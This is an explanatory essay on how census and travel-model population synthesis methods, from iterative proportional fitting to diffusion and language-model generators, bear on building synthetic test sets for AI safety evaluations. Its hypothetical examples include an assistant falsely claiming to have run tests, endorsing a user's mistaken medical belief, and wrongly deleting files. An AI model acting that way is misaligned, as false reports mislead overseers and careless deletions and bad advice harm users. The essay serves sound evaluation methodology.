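# Expanding a few real records into synthetic behavioural data: what survey and census synthesis implies for AI safety evaluations

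## What seed-based synthesis is, and what an AI safety test set needs from it

Seed-based synthesis means building a large artificial dataset from a small set of real records, usually together with known facts about the population they came from. Census statisticians and transport planners have done this for decades because they need data on whole populations that they either may not publish or never collected. People who test AI systems for dangerous or unwanted behaviour now do something similar when they give a language model a few example conversations and have it write hundreds more. Anthropic's open-source tool Bloom generates many test scenarios from a description of a behaviour, while its companion Petri uses a model to probe the system under test in conversation, following a researcher's instructions.

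Suppose a team at an AI company has found 20 real conversations in which its assistant behaved badly. In some, the assistant claimed to have run tests it never ran. In others, it went along with a user's mistaken idea about a medicine. A new model is nearly ready, and the team wants 1,000 test cases for it. So the team gives the 20 conversations to a language model, the generator, which writes 50 variants of each. The team then runs the new model, the target model, on all 1,000 cases, and a third model, the judge, scores the replies. If the target model fails 30 cases, its failure rate on the test set is 3%. How well that figure reflects the failure rate in real use depends on how the 1,000 cases relate to the conversations users actually have.

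A transport planner has a similar problem. She wants a list of every household in a city, with its size, income and cars, so that a computer model can simulate who drives where, but she can't get one. *Previous Work*, the literature review of a thesis on population synthesis, explains that in many countries the census office instead publishes tables of one or two attributes for each small area, and a small sample of complete individual records from a much larger area. She has to expand the sample into a full list of the city's households that agrees with the tables.

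The planner starts from a better position than the team. Her census office drew its sample to represent the population, whereas the team picked its 20 conversations because they went wrong, so it can't use them to estimate how common failure is. The planner can also check her city against published totals, while the team has totals only if someone at the company has counted.

### The terms

A record is one unit of data. In a census, it is a person or household with its attributes. In an evaluation, it is the part of a conversation that comes before the reply being tested, because the target model writes that reply. Data with one row per record is called microdata. The seed is the small set of records that synthesis starts from, such as the census office's sample or the team's 20 conversations. The target population is everything the synthetic data should represent, such as all households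 in the city or all the conversations users will have with the new model next month.

Sorting the records by their attributes produces a cross-table. A cell is one combination of values, such as two-person households with one car, or health questions in Spanish to an assistant that can browse the web. A margin is the total or share for a single attribute, such as the 30% of households without a car or the 10% of conversations about health. The joint distribution is the share of records in each cell, and the margins do not determine it. If half of all households are single people and half have no car, the carless households could be all of the single people or none of them. If 10% of conversations concern health and 10% come from users in distress, the overlap could be anywhere from zero to 10% of all conversations, which matters a good deal when testing for bad medical advice.

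Most cells of a seed table are empty, for one of two reasons. A structural zero is a combination that cannot occur. *Previous Work* gives the example of a girl aged ten or under who has a child. Among conversations, it might be a user's opening message that complains about the assistant's second answer. A sampling zero is a combination that exists in the population but not in the seed. The textbook chapter *Population synthesis* mentions an old man who still works. If the sample has no such man, reweighting the people in it will never produce one. Likewise, the team's seed might contain nobody asking about an overdose in Portuguese, though such users exist. With ten topics, five languages, three lengths, four moods, and tools or no tools, the team's table has 1,200 cells. Twenty conversations can fill at most 20 of them, so at least 1,180 are empty, and nobody can tell from the seed alone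 which of those are impossible.

Fidelity is how closely generated records resemble real ones, both individually and in their proportions. A synthetic household of two people with nine cars is individually unrealistic, and a city where half the households look like that also gets the proportions wrong. A generated user who describes a software problem in three tidy sentences also has low fidelity if real users mostly paste half an error log and type "still broken". Diversity, or coverage, is how much of the target population's variety the generated records include. A synthetic city without working pensioners lacks coverage, and so does a set of 1,000 test conversations that are all about code.

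Kim and Bansal (2022), in *A Deep Generative Model for Feasible and Diverse Population Synthesis*, point out that a generator that fills in sampling zeros (real combinations the sample missed) will also produce some structural zeros (impossible combinations), and that in practice none can recover all of the former without producing any of the latter. It can also be hard to see how much a seed leaves out. *Generating Feasible and Diverse Synthetic Populations Using Diffusion Models* (2025) compared a hypothetical population with a sample from it. The sample held only 30,820 of the population's 264,005 attribute combinations, or 11.67%, but those combinations described 56.35% of the people, because common combinations are more likely to be sampled. The 233,185 missing combinations were mostly rare, but together they accounted for nearly 44% of the population.

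| | Census and travel models | AI safety evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | Sample of full records, often 1–5% of the population | A few real or hand-written conversations |
| How the seed arose | Drawn to represent the population | Picked, often because something went wrong |
| Known totals | Published census tables | Usage statistics, where the company keeps them |
| Generator | Reweighting, or a model fitted to the sample | A language model with instructions |
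| Use of the result | Simulating travel, or releasing data safely | Running the target model and scoring its replies |

### Where the methods come from

The oldest of these methods is iterative proportional fitting, which rescales a table repeatedly until its margins match known totals. Fienberg (1970), in *An Iterative Procedure for Estimation in Contingency Tables*, credits Deming and Stephan (1940) with first proposing it, although a 1937 German publication on the telephone industry seems to have preceded them. Deming and Stephan wanted to correct a noisy sample table using exact totals for the same population. Rubin proposed synthetic data in 1993 to protect confidentiality. According to *30 Years of Synthetic Data* (Drechsler and Haensch, 2024), he suggested treating everyone a survey had not sampled as missing data, filling in their answers several times from a statistical model, and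 publishing random samples of these filled-in populations. The public would get usable microdata without any respondent's real answers, but the data would be only as good as the model. Beckman, Baggerly and McKay (1996), in *Creating synthetic baseline populations*, built artificial households for travel models. They fitted the 1990 census sample to the census tables, then copied households from the sample in the resulting proportions. In their tests on artificial census tracts, the joint distribution of household size and vehicles was close to the truth. Their largest table had 11,760 cells, of which only 609 were nonzero, and any cell that was empty in the seed sample stayed empty in the result.

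About ten years ago, deep learning changed what people could synthesise and why they did it. Snoke (2026), in *How Should We Measure Empirical Risk when Synthesizing Population Data?*, describes how synthesis spread from protecting confidentiality to data augmentation, where companies need more training examples than they have collected. The terminology became looser as the uses spread. Turner, Stoel and de Wolf (2026), in *Synthetic Data Terminology in Official Statistics*, would reserve "synthetic" for unit-level data generated by a model estimated on real microdata, and use "simulated" for data built from summary figures and expert knowledge. By that standard, test cases expanded from scenarios an expert made up look more like simulated data, though AI evaluators tend to call them synthetic too.

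### Why evaluators synthesise at all

Rubin's reason also applies to chat logs. Real user conversations are private, so laboratories usually cannot share them with academics or independent researchers, as OpenAI notes on its alignment blog. Inside a laboratory, the problem is more often that examples are scarce. If a behaviour appears once in 10,000 conversations, someone has to screen about 200,000 to collect 20 examples. Logs also go out of date as people change how they use a model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), an OpenAI paper, lists new applications, new tools, world events and the seasons among the causes of such changes, and treats its forecasts as conditional on the traffic sampled.

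Outside the companies, evaluators have mostly written their own material. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 144 open datasets for language-model safety, published between June 2018 and December 2024. People, mostly the researchers themselves, wrote 70 of them by hand. Another 26 consisted of templates with slots to fill; one of these, HolisticBias, expanded 26 sentence templates into 459,800 test cases. Language models entirely wrote 21 of the 102 datasets released since 2023. Others began as a small expert-written seed, such as a set of cyberattack instructions that one group expanded to 1,000 prompts with a Llama model. Very few datasets contained natural conversations between users and models. Röttger and colleagues doubt that templates and generators can reproduce the "messiness" of real use. They also say that the growing attention to jailbreaks (prompts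 built to defeat a model's safety training) leaves out vulnerable people who mean no harm. Their count stops in 2024, so it probably understates how much of today's test material comes from language models.

### Estimating prevalence and finding failures

Evaluators want to use a test set to estimate prevalence, the rate at which a behaviour occurs in the target population of conversations, and to find failures that nobody knew about. A test set of fixed size has trouble doing both, because estimating prevalence requires the right proportions of each kind of conversation, which leaves few rare cases to search for unknown failures.

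Let $\pi_c$ be the share of real conversations that fall in cell $c$, and $r_c$ the rate at which the target model misbehaves there. Prevalence is then

$$p = \sum_c \pi_c r_c .$$

A test set whose cells have shares $q_c$ estimates $\sum_c q_c r_c$ instead, and is off by $\sum_c (q_c - \pi_c)\, r_c$. Its chance of finding at least one failure is $1 - \prod_c (1 - r_c)^{n_c}$, where $n_c$ is the number of test cases in cell $c$. This chance does not depend on the true shares $\pi_c$, so an evaluator who wants to find failures should put test cases in the cells where the model is likely to fail, even if real use rarely falls in them.

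Suppose an assistant that can edit files has a million conversations a week. In 990,000 of them, the requests are ordinary and it misbehaves once in every 10,000 conversations. In the other 10,000, the user is in a hurry to free up disk space, and 2% of the time the assistant deletes something it shouldn't. That makes 99 + 200 = 299 failures, a prevalence of about 0.03%. A test set of 1,000 cases in the true proportions has 990 ordinary cases and 10 hurried ones, and there is a 74% chance that it will show no failures. A set with 500 of each will almost certainly show at least one failure, and about ten on average. But its raw failure rate will be about 1%, roughly 34 times the prevalence.

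The first set is right on average, and with 100,000 cases it would give a decent estimate. The second can be partly corrected by weighting each half by its true share of use, which gives an expected result of $0.99 \times 0.01\% + 0.01 \times 2\%$, or 0.03% again. But 500 ordinary cases will most likely contain no failure, so the estimate will tend to land near 0.02%, a third too low. Weighting also requires knowing that hurried requests make up 1% of use, and it can't correct for a cell with no test cases.

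The team with 20 bad conversations has built something like the second set, but without the known shares. Its 3% is the new model's failure rate on variants of failures the team already knew about. That is a sensible way to check whether a fix has held, but not an estimate of how often users will see failures.

Evaluators easily slide from looking for failures to estimating how often they happen. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) recounts that red teaming, the deliberate attempt to make a model misbehave, used to supply qualitative information about weak points and now increasingly yields "attack success rates". It says evaluators should define the population quantity each rate is meant to estimate before they compare rates. OpenAI's results suggest how much the choice of test cases matters. Its researchers replayed recent real conversations up to the assistant's reply and had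 an unreleased model write that reply. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that, among behaviours whose real rate later changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, this method predicted the direction of change 92% of the time. A baseline built from deliberately challenging prompts did so 54% of the time, barely better than chance. However, replay can find only failures that occur in the sampled conversations, and the researchers recommend other methods for rare, severe risks.

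A clean result on a hard test set also does not, by itself, show that a model behaves well in ordinary use. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compared AdvBench and HarmBench, two public collections of harmful requests, with 9,089 real user queries, and found that the benchmarks occupy a narrow region separate from everyday traffic. Inferring anything about deployment from zero failures on these benchmarks requires a further assumption, for instance that a model which refuses blunt requests for harm also behaves well when nobody is attacking it. The benchmarks might still resemble what real attackers type, but checking that would take a large public collection of real attacks, and no such collection is known, according to the paper.

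## Fitting a seed to known totals

The team with 20 bad conversations had no figures for real use against which to weigh its test cases. Suppose someone at the company has now counted. Out of every 1,000 conversations with the assistant, 300 concern health and 700 concern coding; in 100 the user is distressed and in 900 the user is calm. Nobody has counted the combinations. The team sorts its seed by the same two attributes:

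| Seed | Distressed | Calm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Coding | 1 | 11 | 12 |
| Total | 5 | 15 | 20 |

Distressed users make up 25% of the seed but only 10% of real use. Iterative proportional fitting (IPF) combines the two sources, taking the totals from the company's count and the connection between topic and mood from the seed. The method is also called raking, biproportional fitting and the RAS algorithm, among other names. *Evaluating the performance of Iterative Proportional Fitting for spatial microsimulation* (Lovelace, Birkin and colleagues, 2015) traces these names to different branches of research. For now, we treat the 20 conversations as a fair sample of use, although they aren't one and the difference matters.

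### The procedure

Let $n_{ij}$ be the seed count in row $i$ and column $j$, and let $N_{i+}$ and $N_{+j}$ be the known row and column totals. IPF starts from $m^{(0)}_{ij} = n_{ij}$ and repeats two steps. It scales each row to its known total, then each column:

$$m^{(k+\frac12)}_{ij} = m^{(k)}_{ij}\,\frac{N_{i+}}{\sum_{j'} m^{(k)}_{ij'}}, \qquad m^{(k+1)}_{ij} = m^{(k+\frac12)}_{ij}\,\frac{N_{+j}}{\sum_{i'} m^{(k+\frac12)}_{i'j}} .$$

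In the example, the first step multiplies the health row by 300/8 = 37.5 and the coding row by 700/12 = 58.3. The topic totals are now right, but the table has 208 distressed conversations instead of 100. So the second step multiplies the distressed column by 0.48 and the calm column by 1.14. This makes the topic totals wrong again, though by less than before, and the next round starts from there.

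| | Health, distressed | Health, calm | Coding, distressed | Coding, calm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 4 | 4 | 1 | 11 |
| Round 1, rows | 150.0 | 150.0 | 58.3 | 641.7 |
| Round 1, columns | 72.0 | 170.5 | 28.0 | 729.5 |
| Round 2, rows | 89.1 | 210.9 | 25.9 | 674.1 |
| Round 2, columns | 77.5 | 214.5 | 22.5 | 685.5 |
| Limit | 78.2 | 221.8 | 21.8 | 678.2 |

After a third round, every cell is within one conversation of its final value. With more attributes, each round has one step per known margin. A margin can itself be a cross-table, such as topic by language. Population synthesisers routinely handle eight or more attributes, according to *The Fragility Of Synthetic Populations Over Time* (2026).

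### What the fitted table keeps from the seed

In the seed, the odds of distress are 4 to 4 among health conversations and 1 to 11 among coding conversations. The ratio of these odds is

$$\theta = \frac{n_{11}\,n_{22}}{n_{12}\,n_{21}} = \frac{4 \times 11}{4 \times 1} = 11 .$$

Multiplying a whole row or column by a constant multiplies the top and bottom of this fraction by that constant, so the odds ratio is still 11 after every step. In the fitted table, 78.2 × 678.2 divided by 221.8 × 21.8 is 11, apart from rounding. In a larger table, the fitting preserves the odds ratio for any two rows and any two columns.

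The fitted table is also the closest one to the seed, in a particular sense, of all the tables with the right margins. It minimises the relative entropy

$$\sum_{i,j} \hat{p}_{ij} \ln \frac{\hat{p}_{ij}}{p_{ij}},$$

where $p_{ij}$ is a cell's share of the seed and $\hat{p}_{ij}$ its share of the fitted table. Deming and Stephan believed that their method minimised a weighted sum of squared differences. Stephan later realised that it did so only approximately, as *Previous Work* recounts, and Ireland and Kullback identified relative entropy as the right criterion in 1968.

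How much of the result comes from the totals, and how much from the seed? When the known totals cover one attribute at a time, the logarithm of each cell's change is a constant plus one term per attribute:

$$\ln \frac{\hat{N}_{ij}}{n_{ij}} = \lambda + \lambda_i + \lambda_j .$$

The larger table has 1,200 cells, covering ten topics, five languages, three lengths, four moods, and tools or no tools. Its margins supply only 1 + 9 + 4 + 2 + 3 + 1 = 20 independent numbers, which IPF uses to adjust all the cells. Everything else, including how the attributes go together, comes from the seed.

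The formula also assumes that real use can differ from the seed in how common each topic and each mood is, but not in how strongly topic and mood are connected. *Inferring Dynamic Networks from Marginals with Iterative Proportional Fitting* (Chang, Koehler and colleagues, 2024) uses IPF to estimate hourly movements between neighbourhoods and public places, and gives an example where this assumption would fail. If a place offers a discount to older people at a certain hour, people from neighbourhoods with many older residents will visit it more at that hour, and no combination of row and column factors can reproduce the change.

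The team's seed also violates the assumption because the team chose conversations that went wrong. If $r_{ij}$ is the failure rate in cell $(i,j)$, the odds ratio among failures is the odds ratio in real use multiplied by $r_{11}r_{22}/(r_{12}r_{21})$. If the old model failed distressed health users four times as often as anyone else, an odds ratio of 11 among failures corresponds to an odds ratio of 2.75 in real use, and the correct number of distressed health conversations is about 51 per 1,000 rather than 78. IPF would correct the selection only if a conversation's chance of entering the seed were the product of a factor for its topic and a factor for its mood.

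*Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (Song and Hong, 2026) compares a million synthetic Korean personas, released by NVIDIA, with the official population register across 204 cells, each a combination of sex, age group and province. Before fitting, the total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences in cell shares) was 1.81 percentage points. This is the largest possible error in the share of any group built from those cells. Raking the personas to the official margins reduced the distance to 0.73 points, so about two fifths of the discrepancy remained even though every margin matched. A million random draws from the official table would be off by about 0.51 points.

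Song and Hong could remove the rest because the register contains the full cross-table and no cell of the persona data was empty. They weighted each cell by its official share divided by its share of the personas, a method called poststratification. The team could do the same if the company had counted topic and mood together.

The totals can be wrong or out of date, and IPF will still match them exactly. The registered Korean population shifted by 1.60 percentage points on the same measure between January 2025 and April 2026. A chatbot's traffic can presumably change faster than a country's age structure.

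### How little twenty conversations fix

With the margins known, a single unknown remains in the two-by-two table. If $x$ is the number of distressed health conversations per 1,000, the other cells are $300 - x$, $100 - x$ and $600 + x$, and $x$ solves

$$\frac{x\,(600 + x)}{(300 - x)(100 - x)} = \theta .$$

For $\theta = 11$ this gives 78.2. But the 11 comes from 20 conversations, one of which is the only coding conversation with a distressed user. The usual approximate 95% interval for an odds ratio is

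$$\exp\!\left(\ln 11 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\tfrac14 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac11 + \tfrac1{11}}\right),$$

or about 0.93 to 130. The approximation is rough with counts this small, but the width is real, and nearly two thirds of the sum under the root comes from that one conversation. An odds ratio of 0.93 puts 29 distressed health conversations in every 1,000; an odds ratio of 130 puts 97. The number of distressed coding conversations correspondingly falls from 71 to 3. Every one of these tables has exactly 300 health conversations and exactly 100 distressed users, so checking the margins cannot tell them apart.

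The difference between the tables would directly change an estimate of prevalence. If the new model gave dangerous advice in 10% of distressed health conversations and never elsewhere, the prevalence of dangerous advice would be 0.29% under the first table and 0.97% under the last. A seed of 2,000 conversations in the same proportions would narrow the range for distressed health conversations to between 74 and 82 per 1,000.

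### Empty cells

Suppose the seed contained no distressed coding user. Zero times any factor is zero, so that cell stays empty. The 100 distressed users in the totals must then all be health users, and the fitted table becomes 100, 200, 0 and 700. IPF converges to it quickly and matches every margin. Losing one record has moved the estimate for distressed health users from 78 to 100, and a team that checked only the fit would have no reason to suspect an error.

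Zeros in the seed can prevent a fit. If the seed has no empty cells and the row and column totals add up to the same number, IPF always converges to a single table. With zeros, it converges if and only if some table has the required margins and is empty wherever the seed is empty. Brossard and Leuridan (2016) work out what happens in each case in *Iterated proportional fitting procedure and infinite products of stochastic matrices*. With one empty cell, every coding conversation has to be calm, so the condition is that coding conversations must not outnumber calm ones. The totals of 700 coding conversations and 900 calm ones meet this condition.

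If health made up only 100 of every 1,000 conversations, the 900 coding conversations would use up all 900 calm ones. Every health conversation would have to be distressed, and IPF would slowly shrink the health-calm cell to zero even though the seed has four calm health conversations. *Zero patterns in multi-way binary contingency tables with uniform margins* (2025) describes this effect for tables whose categories all have equal totals, where one zero in a two-by-two table forces a second. If health made up only 50, no table could match both sets of totals, since 100 distressed conversations cannot fit into 50 health conversations. IPF would then alternate forever between a table with 100 distressed health conversations, which matches the mood totals, and one with 50, which matches the topic totals.

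A generator can omit a group of people as easily as a small sample can. In *Using Zero-Shot LLM-Generated Survey Data for Geographically Explicit Population Synthesis*, Anderson, Von Hoene and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro write health-survey records for adults in Colorado and Mississippi without showing them any real ones, then used the results as seeds. GPT's records included nobody without health insurance, and fitting them to census totals for age, race, gender, income and education could not add any uninsured people.

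Analysts can deal with an empty cell in several ways, all of which lose some detail. They can merge categories until the cell is no longer empty. Guo and Bhat, in *Population Synthesis for Microsimulating Travel Behavior*, give the example of using 6 household types instead of 12, which leaves fewer false zeros but makes the whole simulation coarser. Some planners merge any category below a threshold, such as 5% of records, with a neighbouring one. Analysts can also use fewer attributes. The thesis chapter *Method Improvements* sorted 9,061 Toronto families by eight attributes and then dropped one attribute at a time. By the time three attributes were left, most cells contained a family. The team could merge distressed and calm users, but then it could no longer ask about distress. It would lose less by merging coding questions with spreadsheet questions.

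Another common remedy is to put a small number in the empty cell, but the result depends on the number. With 0.01 in the distressed-coding cell, the fitted table has 0.3 such conversations per 1,000. With 0.5 it has 13, and with 1 it is back to 22. The data provide no basis for choosing among these numbers. Guo and Bhat report that Beckman and colleagues tried the remedy on census data and did not recommend it, because it worked no better than stopping IPF after a fixed number of rounds. Replacing every zero also puts records into impossible cells. Chang and colleagues therefore propose an algorithm that changes the seed as little as possible while guaranteeing convergence. It would not help the team, because IPF already converges on their table and the algorithm would leave the zero unchanged.

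The third remedy is to borrow from a larger population. A planner whose sample for one district has no large carless families can take their share from the sample for the whole region. Cho, Bellemans and colleagues (2014) warn in *Synthetic Population Techniques in Activity-Based Research* that this can erase what is particular to the district, for instance by giving a rural area rich residents it does not have. The team could borrow from the company's other assistants. If topic and mood had an odds ratio of 5 there, the fitted table would have 36 distressed coding conversations per 1,000. Borrowing at least rests on observations, and the team can state and question its assumption that topic and mood are related in the same way for users of the different assistants. For tables with hundreds of empty cells, planners have also used generative models that learn which unseen combinations are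 plausible.

### From weights to whole records

The fitted table contains 78.2 distressed health conversations and 21.8 distressed coding conversations per 1,000, but a simulation needs whole people and a test set needs whole conversations. Dividing each fitted cell by its seed count gives a weight for each record. Each of the four distressed health conversations represents 19.6 conversations per 1,000, each of the four calm health conversations 55.4, the one distressed coding conversation 21.8, and each of the eleven calm coding conversations 61.7.

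Rounding expected counts to whole numbers works in a table of four large cells but fails when many cells are small. The textbook chapter *Population synthesis without microdata* gives the example of four people spread evenly over three categories. Each category gets 1.33 people, which rounds to 1, so the total falls from four to three. In a table of 1,200 cells, rounding would delete every combination with an expected count below a half, and those are mostly the unusual conversations an evaluator wants to keep.

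Beckman and colleagues instead chose which households to copy by drawing cells at random in proportion to the fitted table. *A Simulation of Ageing and Care Accessibility in Italian Inner Areas* (2025) draws the records themselves, with replacement and in proportion to their weights, to create, for example, 500 elderly residents per municipality. Random draws match the margins on average but not exactly. In 1,000 draws from the team's table, the number of distressed users would typically differ from the known total of 100 by about nine.

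A method called "truncate, replicate, sample" reduces this error. It copies each record as many times as the whole-number part of its weight and uses random draws only for the remainder. The whole-number parts give the team 988 conversations (4 × 19, 4 × 55, 21 and 11 × 61). The last 12 are drawn at random, with each record's chance depending on its leftover fraction. If no record can gain more than one extra copy, the number of distressed users must be between 97 and 102.

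Copying a record copies all its attributes, including those that nobody fitted. Anderson and colleagues did not fit smoking or body mass index in their experiment. They measured error with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for completely different ones. In the Mississippi population they built from GPT's records, fitting reduced the error for smoking from 0.093 to 0.023 but raised the error for body mass index from 0.008 to 0.048. Fitting the margins can therefore make an unfitted attribute less accurate. In the team's case, if the one distressed coding user writes in broken English, all 22 copies will too.

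Copying is also less useful in an evaluation than in a travel model. Twenty-two identical households can live on different streets and make different journeys, but running 22 copies of a conversation only measures how the target model varies on that conversation, not how it responds to other distressed programmers. (Uneven weights make a sample less informative in any case, as if it had fewer records.) The team therefore has its generator write variants, and can at least use the fitted table to decide how many of each kind to request.

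Planners usually need a synthetic population to match known totals for both households and people. A single table cannot do this, because the census counts households by size and persons by gender, and Guo and Bhat point out that nobody can cross-tabulate a count of households with a count of persons. If a planner fits only the household totals, the synthetic city may end up with too many men. One solution, iterative proportional updating, gives each household in the sample a weight and adjusts the weights to fit the household totals and the person totals in turn. Guo and Bhat instead draw households one at a time, checking each against the counts still needed at both levels before adding it. A company with separate statistics on users and conversations faces the same difficulty, because one user may account for hundreds of conversations.

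Combinatorial optimisation avoids fractions by working with whole records. It starts with a random selection and keeps swapping records in and out as long as this improves the fit to the totals. Williamson and colleagues, who introduced it to population synthesis in 1998, matched the census tables more closely than Beckman and colleagues had, because no random draw worsened the fit afterwards. But the method is not designed to preserve the sample's odds ratios, and *Previous Work* warns that it may overfit, because it has more adjustable weights than the area has people. An evaluator could use it to pick 1,000 test cases from 10,000 generated candidates so that the totals for topic, mood and language match real use. The links between those attributes would still come partly from the generator and partly from the order of the swaps.

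### Fitting without a seed

If the team had the company's totals but no conversations, it could still run IPF by putting a 1 in every cell. A table of ones has an odds ratio of 1, and IPF preserves it. Fitting then takes a single round and gives each cell its row total times its column total, divided by the grand total:

$$\hat{N}_{ij} = \frac{N_{i+}\,N_{+j}}{N} .$$

The result is 30 distressed health conversations, 270 calm ones, 70 distressed coding conversations and 630 calm ones. Distress is equally common in both topics, which amounts to assuming, without any data, that topic and mood are independent.

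The approach is common where only totals exist. *Generating Synthetic Unit-Record Data from Published Marginal Tables* (Lee, 2007) surveys ways of making individual records from published tables alone. *GenWorld* (2026), which builds city populations for studies with language-model agents, fits age and gender in each census tract from a starting table that can be uniform. Analysts can improve on a uniform table by entering zeros for impossible combinations. They can also fit to two-way tables where these exist. *Population synthesis without microdata* gives the example of a district with 150 graduates, of whom 60 are men and 50 are young. Splitting the young graduates by the ratio of men to women among all graduates gives 20 young men and 30 young women, which is correct only if age and sex are unrelated among graduates.

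The error from assuming independence depends on the attributes. For sex, age group and province in Korea, Song and Hong found that a table with perfect margins and no links between the attributes was off by up to 5.2 percentage points, about seven times the error of the raked personas. NVIDIA's generator treated some other attributes as independent, and *Marginal Alignment Does Not Guarantee Joint-Distribution Fidelity* (2026), an earlier audit of the same personas, found that matching the margins did not make combinations of those attributes match. Topic and mood are probably more closely linked than sex and province, since people ask about their health partly because they are worried. But the team's 20 conversations, even taken as a fair sample, cannot rule out independence, because the interval for the odds ratio, 0.93 to 130, just includes 1.

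## Generating combinations that the seed lacks

Fitting leaves at least 1,180 of the team's 1,200 cells empty, however good the company's totals are. Travel planners have a milder version of this problem, and over the past decade or so many of them have turned to generative models. A generative model assigns a probability to every combination, including those absent from the seed, and draws new records according to these probabilities. The seed count for an unseen combination is zero, so its probability has to come from an assumption, which differs between kinds of model.

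### How the models work

A Bayesian network replaces the full cross-table with several small tables, one per attribute. Each small table gives the distribution of its attribute for given values of one or a few others, called its parents:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_d) = \prod_{i=1}^{d} P\big(x_i \mid \text{parents}(x_i)\big).$$

A search program chooses the links by trying changes to the network and keeping those that improve the fit to the seed. To draw a record, the method goes through the attributes in order and picks each value at random, given the values of that attribute's parents.

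Suppose that 2 of the team's 12 coding conversations are in Portuguese, and that the only one with a distressed user is not. If mood and language each depend only on topic, the network gives a distressed Portuguese-speaking coder a probability of 12/20 × 1/12 × 2/12, or about 8 in 1,000, although the seed contains no such person. This figure assumes that mood and language are unrelated among coders. The same kind of assumption can also create impossible records. If "opening message" and "complains about an earlier answer" each depend only on topic, the network will generate opening messages that complain about an earlier answer. And if the seed had no distressed coder, the table for mood given topic would contain a zero, so the network, like iterative proportional fitting, could not generate one.

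Simulation methods such as Markov chain Monte Carlo work from conditional distributions too. They start with an arbitrary record and repeatedly redraw one attribute given the current values of the others, until the records follow the joint distribution that the conditional distributions imply. Abbasi, Patterson and Farooq (2026) note in *Feasible and Novel Synthetic Population Generation with Tabular and Sequential Travel Attributes* that such methods can create people who are not in the sample, but rely on strong structural assumptions and work poorly with many attributes.

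Neural networks learn the links between attributes without anyone specifying them. A variational autoencoder has an encoder that maps each record to a small region of an abstract space and a decoder that maps points in that space back to records. Training makes the reconstructions accurate while keeping the regions close to a normal distribution, so few gaps remain between them. To generate a synthetic record, the analyst draws a random point from the normal distribution and decodes it. A point between those of two real people may decode to a person who shares attributes with both, but that combination of attributes may be impossible.

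In a generative adversarial network, a generator turns random numbers into records and a second network scores how real each record looks. Training alternates between improving how well the scores separate real records from generated ones and adjusting the generator so that its records score higher. The trained generator then makes new records from new random numbers. These networks are prone to mode collapse, in which the generator keeps producing common combinations and drops less common ones, even some that are in the seed.

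To train a diffusion model, an analyst adds noise to real records in many small steps until nothing recognisable remains, and trains a network to predict the noise. To draw a new record, they start from pure noise and remove the predicted noise step by step. The model in *Generating Feasible and Diverse Synthetic Populations Using Diffusion Models* takes 1,000 steps and then picks the highest-scoring value for each attribute.

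A language model can generate combinations that the seed lacks if the analyst writes each record as text. Lim, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *A Large Language Model for Feasible and Diverse Population Synthesis*, turned every attribute into a short sentence about "the respondent" and fine-tuned a small model to predict each next word. To generate a person, they gave the model the beginning of the first sentence and let it complete the rest. Regularities from the model's original training text may help where the seed has no examples. For instance, a model trained on ordinary prose should rarely produce a six-year-old who owns a car, even if nobody has written a rule against it.

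### Measuring feasibility and diversity

Kim and Bansal score a synthetic population on two measures. Let $X$ be the population of $N$ people and $\hat X$ the $M$ generated records. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat x_j \in X\big], \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[x_i \in \hat X\big],$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the other set contains the same combination of attributes and 0 otherwise. Precision measures feasibility: the share of generated records whose combination exists in the population. Recall measures diversity: the share of the population whose combination appears at least once among the generated records. Missing a common combination therefore costs more recall than missing a rare one. (Free text has no cells to match, so researchers there use versions based on nearest neighbours.)

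Raising one score tends to lower the other, because real combinations missing from the seed can't be distinguished from impossible ones using the seed alone. To generate more of the real ones, a model has to shift probability away from combinations in the seed, and some of that probability goes to impossible ones.

Kim and Bansal looked for a way to distinguish real combinations that the seed lacks from impossible ones. They guessed that the real ones differ from some seed record in only a few attributes, and that the impossible ones lie further from the seed. The records their models generated mostly fitted this pattern, so they added a training penalty for distance from the nearest seed record. In the adversarial network, feasibility rose from 79.7% to 89.0%, but recall fell from 80.2% to 74.7% and the number of distinct combinations fell from 279,336 to 155,586. The trade-off was better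 in the autoencoder, where feasibility rose by 7.4 percentage points and recall fell by 1.1.

Distance is a crude guide, though. Kim and Bansal point out that people aged 55–60 and 60–65 may differ more than other neighbouring age groups, because of retirement. In a conversation, changing one attribute, such as whether a message comes first or third, can make a possible case impossible.

Recall also depends on how many records the analyst generates. A combination with a one-in-a-million probability under the model has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in a million draws, but only a 0.1% chance in 1,000. A generator that achieves 80% recall over a million records will therefore not achieve it for a team that needs only 1,000 test cases.

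### Copying the seed, training on it, and prompting with it

Lim and colleagues used these measures to compare six methods. They merged South Korean travel surveys from 2010, 2016 and 2021 and treated the result as a whole population, in which each person has 13 attributes with 70 categories in all. The seed is a 5% random sample of 53,315 people, and it lacks the attribute combinations of nearly 44% of the population. Lim and colleagues give the population size as 1,006,391, but two other papers on the same surveys give 1,066,319, and the seed is 5% of that larger figure. Each method generated about a million people. The table adds two results from the other papers, for Kim and Bansal's Bayesian network and the diffusion model.

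| Method | Feasibility | Recall | Distinct combinations | Margin error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the seed | 100% | 56.4% | 30,837 | 0.008 |
| Bayesian network | 73.7% | 78.4% | 303,723 | 0.009 |
| Variational autoencoder | 73.6% | 81.5% | 331,747 | 0.037 |
| Adversarial network | 81.4% | 80.8% | 263,925 | 0.032 |
| Diffusion model | 81.1% | 83.8% | 288,862 | 0.014 |
| GPT-4o, prompted with examples | 84.6% | 50.2% | 40,666 | 0.220 |
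| GPT-2, fine-tuned, random order | 90.8% | 80.3% | 180,504 | 0.165 |
| GPT-2, fine-tuned, network order | 95.3% | 76.0% | 120,541 | 0.249 |

The margin error is the typical error in a category's share relative to the size of such shares, so 0.25 means shares are typically off by about a quarter.

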